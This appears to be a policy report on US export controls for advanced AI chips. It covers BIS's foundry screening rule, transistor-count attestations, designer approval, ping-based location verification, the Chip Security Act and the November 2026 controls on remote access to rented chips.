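A foundry that packages the chip itself outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries can instead remove the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

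Third, an approved packaging company can make the same attestation. BIS's original list had 24 of these companies, including Amkor, ASE and the foundry operators TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The manufacturer estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, one die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion, and so do two dies of 150. This method usually overstates the true number, so in close cases the manufacturer may estimate the count from the layout file instead.

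If the rule had been in force in 2023, TSMC could not have relied on what Sophgo said, even though Sophgo could still have lied. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized. TSMC would have had to package the dies itself or send them to an approved packager, and whichever company packaged them would have had to attest to the transistor count. If neither could attest to it, TSMC would have had to treat the dies as controlled AI chips.

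### What the transistor count misses

BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of most customers' orders, but a company trying to evade the rule could probably design a controlled AI chip with just under 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. At the same performance per transistor, a 30-billion-transistor chip would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the 4,800 that puts any data-centre chip in 3A090.a. A smaller chip would probably have lower performance per transistor, because it still needs memory connections and other circuits that do no arithmetic. But its TPP would have to be almost three-quarters lower than 5,900 to get below 1,600, where 3A090 stops applying.

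Exporting such a chip to China without a licence would still be illegal, but the foundry would have no duty to presume that the chip is controlled. The limit also allows high-bandwidth memory in packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors, although that memory is one of the clearest signs of an AI accelerator.

Timing also weakens the packager's attestation. A foundry must have the attestation before it ships the die, so the packager has to attest before receiving the die and can only describe the package that the customer says it wants. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chip companies, pointed out this timing problem in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) and used it to argue for dropping the requirement when a foundry ships to an approved packager. The problem is at least as good an argument for a second count once the package is finished.

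### Vetting customers and reporting to BIS

A foundry that makes AI chips for an authorized designer must complete a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are about whether the designer is a genuine company, such as whether it lacks a website or public records contradict its description of its business. Others cover whether it shares managers with a company on a US government screening list and whether it has a parent or subsidiary in China. The rest cover signs of an odd transaction, such as an order too large for the designer's size, an unusually high price or payments from an unrelated third country. Each "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead.

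The form would catch a careless front company more easily than a well-prepared one. Sophgo was a real design firm, so it might have passed many of the questions about whether it was genuine. The questions about quantity and end use are harder to pass, but the foundry can only judge the answers if it knows roughly how many chips such a company could use.

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the AI chips they make for authorized designers. Each report includes the vetting form, the name of each chip's designer, the product names and the quantity sold. BIS chose foundries for this job because very few companies can make chips covered by 3A090.a, while many more design them.

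The standard reporting duty does not cover approved designers, the companies BIS trusts most, but BIS can impose reporting on them if they raise security concerns. Several of these designers have the largest custom chip programmes.

### The argument over enforcement

The foundry rule sets out how manufacturers should classify a chip, but other regulations determine whether a shipment needs a licence. In January 2025, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week as the foundry rule and which covered advanced AI chips worldwide. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Alper reported for Reuters that this also created uncertainty about the foundry rule.

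Members of Congress pressed BIS about foundry orders throughout the summer of 2026. In June, a group of lawmakers wrote that controls which companies could circumvent this way "offer no meaningful protection to American national security", according to Nellis (2026). In July, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that BIS had accidentally removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Without it, she wrote, foundries could again export advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. BIS's May guidance on exports to Chinese companies' overseas units did not mention foundries. A follow-up document in June first appeared under a file name containing "fdd", the abbreviation for foundry due diligence, but BIS later renamed it without explanation.

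Moolenaar's complaint, in a letter of 6 August, was milder. He called the legal position ambiguous and asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. He worried that foundries might decide they no longer had to follow it, but wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and the others had followed it from the start. He also asked whether BIS had found any diversion resulting from failures to follow the rule. Neither he nor Warren named a new case like Sophgo's. The letters show that BIS had left the status of its own rule unclear for more than a year, but they are not evidence that foundries had stopped checking their customers.

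### What changed in November 2026

BIS's rule of 19 November formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries to which exporters still need a licence.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that a manufacturer can no longer use a transistor count, its own or an approved packager's, if the designer is in a restricted country or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. The restricted countries include China, Russia and five that the same rule added, such as Singapore. For these designers, the manufacturer can rely only on a statement from an approved or authorized designer. ETNews says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies from setting up in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor count.

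Combined with the conditions for approved and authorized status, the change leaves designers in very different positions.

| Designer's headquarters | Designer's own figures | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Any country, if BIS has approved the designer | accepted | rarely needed |
| Taiwan or a country that qualifies for authorized status | accepted, if the designer agrees to reporting | accepted |
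| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | accepted only if BIS approves the designer | no longer accepted |
| China | not accepted, and the designer cannot apply | no longer accepted |

The effect on Chinese designers was immediate. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt some of their jobs at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained US licences, leaving them mostly limited to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC said only that it knew about the new rules and would comply where they applied.

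Morrison Foerster notes that the new restriction depends on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A front company can still operate outside the restricted countries and conceal its Chinese owner, and a manufacturer that fails to discover the owner can still rely on a transistor count. The change rules out the most obvious locations for a front company, but foundries still have to find out who owns their customers.

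Authorized status will also become harder to keep. Until the end of 2026, a company in a qualifying country can have it without applying, provided it agrees to the reporting. After that, it must have applied to become an approved designer, and its authorized status ends 180 days after the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally set the application deadline for April. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. A company still loses its authorized status if BIS takes longer than 180 days to decide on its application.

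### Which custom chip designers BIS has approved

BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies. It included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Nvidia and AMD, as well as the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. BIS expected the April extension to add about 20 more approved designers.

OpenAI should be able to qualify as an authorized designer until the end of the year because it is a US company with a chip in production. After that, it should be able to qualify by applying for approval. New designers can also apply, since BIS accepts companies with credible plans to design a chip. Applicants have to describe their ownership, list the advanced chips they expect to design, keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A large AI developer can meet these requirements without much difficulty.

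Approval does not exempt a large AI chip from the controls. The presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a is correct for one as powerful as Google's Ironwood TPU, so TSMC has to follow the 3A090.a licence rules wherever it sends the dies.

Approval can also make a designer's chips eligible for a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The exception lets companies send controlled chips to private firms outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage. Under the January 2025 text, chips in 3A090.a qualify only if their designer is approved or authorized. BIS kept the exception in November. The exception could, for example, allow TSMC to send Google's dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia without an individual licence.

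### Who counts as the designer

The rule depends heavily on the word "designer" but does not define it, although BIS added five other definitions when it issued the rule, including one for foundries and one for packaging companies. Nvidia is clearly the designer of its own GPUs, but the designer of a custom chip can be unclear because one company may decide what the chip should do while another works out the physical layout and places the order.

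Whether Broadcom or its customer counts as the designer makes little practical difference for Google's TPU, since Alphabet and Broadcom are both approved. It could matter for OpenAI's first chip, which Broadcom is shipping. If Broadcom is the designer, TSMC does not have to include the chip in its quarterly reports to BIS, because Broadcom is approved. If OpenAI is the designer and has only authorized status, TSMC must complete the vetting form for OpenAI and tell BIS how many chips it makes.

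The purpose of the designer's statement favours having Broadcom make it. BIS limits approval to companies with relevant experience or plans because others could not vouch for a chip's specifications. A partner that has laid out the circuits knows the die area and the number of arithmetic units, so a client would struggle to deceive it about the chip's performance. Broadcom would also risk losing its approval, and with it a very large business, if it gave TSMC false figures.

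The purpose of the vetting form supports treating OpenAI as the customer. Most of the questions are about who owns the customer, what it wants the chips for and whether it could use the number ordered. Details of Broadcom's ownership and finances don't answer these questions when another company will receive the chips. The quarterly report has separate entries for the authorized designer and the designer of each chip, so BIS may have foreseen that the two could be different companies. BIS did not say which company's status counts when they are.

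The uncertainty would matter more with a less familiar client. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with hidden Chinese owners hires an approved design partner to develop an inference chip. If the start-up counts as the designer, the November restriction applies and TSMC needs either BIS approval of the start-up or a licence. If the partner counts as the designer, TSMC may accept the partner's figures and might never ask where the start-up is based. The partner would probably prevent an outright lie about the chip's speed, but it would also have to investigate who owned the start-up.

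BIS could solve most of this by requiring each order to name both the partner and the client, and by checking each company on what it knows. The partner would vouch for the chip's specifications, and the client would answer questions about ownership and use. The foundry would need one more form for each project, and large AI developers have little reason to hide their identity from a foundry that already makes their chips.

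Subsidiaries raise a similar problem. The list names Amazon, but its subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium. The rule did not state that approval of a US company covers its wholly owned subsidiaries wherever they are, so the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that it does.

### Many designers, few foundries

The move away from Nvidia weakens foundry screening less than most forms of oversight, because TSMC has to know a die's process and size to make it, whoever designed it. When Google, Amazon or OpenAI design their own accelerators, there are more customers to check, but the same type of check still applies. Screening doesn't cover China's own foundries, and it ends when the chips leave the manufacturer.

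Custom AI chips also add little work. Most of the large designers and their main partners are already on the approved list, and a foundry cannot overlook a company that orders hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Most of the burden arises because the presumption covers every advanced logic chip, including many from small companies that have never designed an AI accelerator.

BIS expected the original rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That time estimate seems far too low for a vetting form that requires a foundry to look into a company's ownership and explain every suspicious answer.

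The Semiconductor Industry Association gave several examples of costs with little security benefit, including the screening of test chips. Designers often test a new chip on a shared wafer, which carries designs from several customers so that they can split the cost. Each design may yield only a few hundred dies, but each submission has to go through the same procedure as a commercial order. The association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer on each shared run. That is tiny compared with the millions of dies that reached Huawei, but BIS would also need an annual limit to stop a customer from accumulating dies through repeated orders.

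The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. If BIS was worried about these chips being combined, it could limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or fast connections between dies. At the H100's performance per transistor, a 10-billion-transistor chip would have a TPP of about 2,000, only slightly above the minimum for 3A090, and a real design would probably fall below that minimum. This exemption would be much safer than the 30-billion-transistor limit that BIS originally accepted from any customer.

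Small designers in the newly restricted countries have the strongest case for such an exemption. ETNews reports that companies without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts. A Singaporean company that designs a 12-nanometre chip for security cameras could previously rely on its packager's count. Now it must go through a US government review, or its manufacturer must obtain a licence if the company wants the finished chips in Singapore. Google already has approval, although its chips are many times more powerful.

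## Verify where the chips are

Foundry screening ends when the chips leave the manufacturer. After that, US officials have relied mainly on paperwork, tips and occasional site visits to locate exported chips, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. Congress now seems likely to make exporters verify the location of advanced chips. The best-documented smuggling involves Nvidia GPUs, which can pass through several companies before they reach a user. Chips that stay with their designer are much less likely to be smuggled, but checking them remotely may take more preparation.

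### How merchant chips reach China

For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip smuggling at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise said smuggling is easy for two reasons. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the factories are in other countries, so US law enforcement has few chances to intercept a shipment. Second, the chips often pass from the designer through a chain of server makers, distributors and resellers before they reach the user.

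Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

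Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already investigating. Smugglers have also supplied Russia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached the country through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

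By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, these chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that amount if half of all smuggling remains hidden, and ten times that amount if 90% does.

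The industry no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, which Reuters revealed and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. They used the trackers only on shipments they already considered high-risk. These methods have led to several indictments, but BIS can't use them to learn where an ordinary exported chip is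 a year later.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. It has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the designer gives each chip a secret key and records the matching public key, which a server can use to check the chip's signature.
2. After export, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
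3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature, a simple form of attestation, shows that the reply came from the right chip and not from another one closer to the server.

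The distance calculation depends on the speed of light. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and chip need time to process the message. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, since anyone can delay a reply. Radio signals in air travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious overseer would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of reply time.

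The accuracy that an overseer needs depends on how close the server is to China.

| Location of trusted server | Approximate distance to the nearest part of China | A reply rules out China if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 350 km | 3.5 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds |

These distances are to the mainland or Hainan, and the times assume a fibre connection. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore easily rules out China, but the same reply to a server in Seoul does not. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Even so, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds about a third of a millisecond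 to the reply time. This accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

GPS is far more precise than timing, but its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as much harder to falsify, and found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that Nvidia could roll out the firmware update for less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers. Each server would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price per chip in the Russian case, $12.5 million would buy about 330 AI chips.

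The system depends on each chip's key staying secret, because another device with a copy of the key could reply in the chip's place. Voltgrid News mentions a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

A smuggled chip could also fail to reply, but so could a chip that is broken, switched off or in storage. If 1% of a million registered chips are offline on a given day, an overseer has 10,000 missing replies to explain, most of them probably unrelated to smuggling. Missing replies are more useful as evidence when they follow a pattern, for example when every chip that one distributor sold stops replying in the same month. To notice this, the overseer needs a register of who bought which chips. IAPS recommended combining location checks with a central register.

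### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared pings with other ways to locate a chip. Their study covered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

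The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. CSET still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up on a suspicious result.

The simulations measured how much diversion each method would detect, not how much it would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS leads and to make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to pay to evade them. But he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

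Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations. One is that they can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* bases its case against tracking mainly on this point. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but pings could still show that smuggled chips are in Shenzhen. Export controls restrict where chips go as well as who uses them, and a separate BIS rule deals with rental to Chinese companies.

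### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Foster and John Moolenaar were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. As introduced, the act applied to chips that BIS classifies under 3A090 and to computers containing them, which fall under 4A090. According to CSIS, the act would require these products to have "chip security mechanisms" before export.

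The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, rather than the original bill's 180 days, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The requirement would also apply when a company moves a chip between foreign countries or transfers it within one, so it would cover the later sales through which most diversion happens.

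The definition of a chip security mechanism includes periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as software, firmware and hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, signed statements from companies and pings as the main options. The department would choose between them. Signed statements would be the weakest option, because a smuggler could sign a false one.

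The bill's reporting duty may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for verification or repairs, a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations. They would therefore have to report a chip that remains unresponsive, even without evidence of smuggling, as well as any signs of tampering.

Rehman, who has no legal background, criticises the bill for being too slow and too lenient. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, and it could decide not to require them. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record every exported chip's location and user. This is probably the bill's most serious weakness, because officials would struggle to spot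 patterns among silent chips without such a record.

In July 2026, Congress moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and Faisal reports that he gave it on 3 December. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by the next day. Faisal says the measure requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text lets companies choose freely between the two, they will be able to comply using a type of method that CSET found insufficiently secure.

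### Objections and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies opposed the bill from the beginning. In July 2025, they asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

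The companies also worry about losing foreign customers. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no backdoors or "kill switches". If foreign governments see American chips as surveillance devices, some may buy from Huawei instead. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping software would not reveal which models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and that companies such as Nvidia already collect more invasive data about their customers' operations. These points answer the privacy objection fairly well, but a foreign government may not believe them.

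Foster disputes the claim that the requirements are infeasible. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's measures. According to Newsroom America's summary, he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in the measures seeming feasible, but the H100 demonstration makes his account plausible.

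Nvidia has since voluntarily adopted part of this approach. On 30 November, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It assesses location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

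Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia probably shipped more than a million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, so most of its chips are outside the system. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation feature works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. It also reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. The H100 demonstration suggests that at least some older chips could support a location check.

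Foster's account and the demonstration are both about Nvidia, so they don't show whether Google, Amazon or Meta could meet the same requirement with their own chips. The trade association represents many chip companies, and its doubts may be more justified for some of them than for Nvidia.

### Chips that stay with their designer

If Google keeps its TPUs, they don't pass through distributors who could relabel them or shell companies that could disappear. A thief could still take chips from an assembly plant or warehouse, but would have trouble selling them. A stolen TPU needs compatible boards, networking equipment and software, and few potential buyers have any of these. A stolen Nvidia GPU also needs a server, but many companies make suitable ones and many engineers know how to program the chip.

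For these chips, the overseer mainly needs to confirm that a small number of large, well-known buildings contain the chips they should. Random sampling makes this fairly easy. Suppose 1% of the chips at a site are missing. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from a complete list and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of discovering that some are missing.

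A site with 100,000 chips requires about the same sample size as one with 10,000. Inspecting one very large site therefore costs much less per chip than inspecting hundreds of small ones. For a chip with a single owner, this could narrow or even reverse the cost advantage that CSET found for pings. The list of serial numbers should come from the foundry or the design partner, since a company that wanted to hide chips would leave them off its own list.

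A ping system would be harder to extend to custom chips. Each designer would have to put keys into its chips, write firmware that signs the replies and run a service that connects the chips to the trusted servers. Designers could easily share only the trusted servers. Nvidia's work on the H100 doesn't help Amazon with Trainium, and Meta would have to support several generations of MTIA at once.

The cost can be low for a designer whose chips already contain suitable keys. IAPS assumed such keys in its estimate of less than $1 million because Nvidia's chips have them. A designer without them might have to change the silicon, and major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. The March version of the Act requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The Commerce Department could therefore accept audits for custom chips that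 can't reply to pings, and audits would probably work well because there are few sites.

Pings are also weaker evidence when one company controls both ends of the check. If Nvidia verifies the location of GPUs that it sold to a Malaysian cloud company, the two companies have different interests, but Google would be verifying its own TPUs after issuing the keys, writing the firmware and choosing the building. BIS could run the trusted servers, but it would still have to trust Google's record of which key belongs to which chip.

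The Act would not cover many custom chips, because it applies only to chips that leave the United States. Amazon's half a million Trainium chips in Indiana would need no security mechanism, no matter who uses them.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

As long as Google only rented out TPUs, the chips stayed in buildings it ran. That began to change in October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would gain access to up to one million TPUs. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of Ironwood TPU racks directly from Broadcom. OpenAI and Oracle followed with plans for TPUs in October 2026.

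These deals restore part of the chain of companies involved with merchant chips. For a TPU that Oracle offers, Google may be the designer, Broadcom the supplier, another company the assembler, Oracle the operator and Oracle's customer the user. A company that owns its TPUs could later resell them, unless its contract forbids it. As more companies buy TPUs, more engineers learn to use them, so a stolen or resold TPU becomes more valuable.

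So far, the TPU's sales chain is much safer than Nvidia's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle are large US companies that need all the computing power they can get, and they are unlikely to disappear as a shell company in Malaysia might. The risk would rise considerably if Google or Broadcom began selling through distributors or to small cloud companies abroad. Google would then need a system like the location requirement Nvidia introduced for such cloud companies.

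A ping is more informative when Google sells TPUs to another company, because Google can then check the buyer's claims about where the chips are, and BIS can compare the buyer's records with Google's. An overseer would benefit if Google built this system before it had many foreign customers, since Google may be unable to add keys to chips it has already shipped.

### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil tackles diversion by restricting who can receive chips there. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

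Chinese companies' subsidiaries in the five countries already needed licences. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed the requirement for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. That requirement did not stop a locally owned distributor from importing GPUs and sending them on to China. The new rule also covers the distributor.

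| Shipment | Licence under the November rule |
|---|---|
| Google sends TPUs to its own site in Singapore | not needed, with monthly reports |
| Nvidia sells GPUs to Microsoft for a site in Malaysia | not needed, with monthly reports |
| A Singaporean cloud company buys GPUs or TPUs | needed |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys GPUs | needed, as before |

The exemption depends on where the recipient is headquartered, not on who designed the chip, so Microsoft can benefit when it buys from Nvidia. In practice, the exemption helps designers of custom chips more than it helps Nvidia, because they mostly send their chips to their own sites or to other large US companies, while Nvidia also sells to many foreign companies.

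The rule also makes renting more attractive than buying. A Singaporean company that wants its own TPUs has to wait for a licence, but it can rent TPUs at Google's site in Singapore without one, as long as Google may lawfully serve it. This keeps more chips with a few large owners, who are easier to inspect than many small ones.

There are good reasons to treat these owners differently. Known smuggling schemes have mostly relied on shell companies and intermediaries, and Google would risk far more than it could gain by diverting its own TPUs. But the exemption replaces a licence review with a report, and when Google ships TPUs to itself, it also writes the report. BIS learns only what Google says it shipped, so it needs an inspection or another source to confirm that the chips are still there a year later.

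The Chip Security Act could fill this gap. The provisions the House committee passed in March apply to any covered chip a company exports, and the ones Rehman quotes contain no exemption for US owners. If the final text keeps this wording, Google would still not need a licence to send TPUs to Singapore, but the Commerce Department would have to require some way to verify that the chips had not gone on to China.

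## Control who rents the computing power

A location check can confirm that a TPU is in Singapore even if the person using it is in Shanghai. Cloud companies rent out chips over the internet, so a customer can train a model on hardware it doesn't own. For years, US export rules placed almost no limits on this, and Chinese companies rented advanced chips they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

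Rental matters most for custom chips because it is how most outsiders use them. Companies can buy their own Nvidia GPUs, but they have to rent Trainium from Amazon, and most outside users of TPUs still go through Google's cloud. When Google rents a TPU to a foreign customer, there is no shipment for export officials to license.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that export regulations did not apply to a company that provided computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In BIS's view, a company also exported nothing if it let foreigners use a program on its US server, as long as they couldn't download the program or obtain its code.

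The opinion predated the AI chip controls by more than a decade, but it still applied when BIS introduced them in 2022. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* dates the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to November 2023. From then on, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy H100s, but under the opinion it could rent 10,000 of them from a nearby data centre without one.

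The US government knew about the gap. In late 2023, the software trade group BSA wrote to BIS that it understood the agency was considering restrictions on remote access, and reminded the agency of the earlier opinions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have taken limited steps in this direction, but the government never enforced it. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and another in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the later bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled products as well as their export. The bill had not become law by early December.

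BIS added a remote-access condition to its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The condition covers only chips sold under the policy.

### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the best-known case, Megaspeed. The Singapore-based company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials also suspect that some of its chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies.

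Renting out the chips was generally legal as long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed showed that a company could meet this condition and still have close ties to China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China.

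Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Large cloud companies were also planning to keep renting computing power to Chinese customers for years to come. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described investments of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It expected much of this capacity to serve Chinese customers, who had reserved it on five- to seven-year contracts. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

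The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips. For an overseer, rental is still better than smuggling, because the chips stay outside China and their owner can cut off the customer within minutes. But a customer that has finished training a model by then can download and keep it.

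### How the new control works

The rule calls artificial intelligence "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the usual term. Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI accelerators, and the control covers both custom and merchant chips.

The rule controls remote access indirectly. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted customers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to classify them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says the rule treats remote access as an export, but Wiley Rein notes that it narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it.

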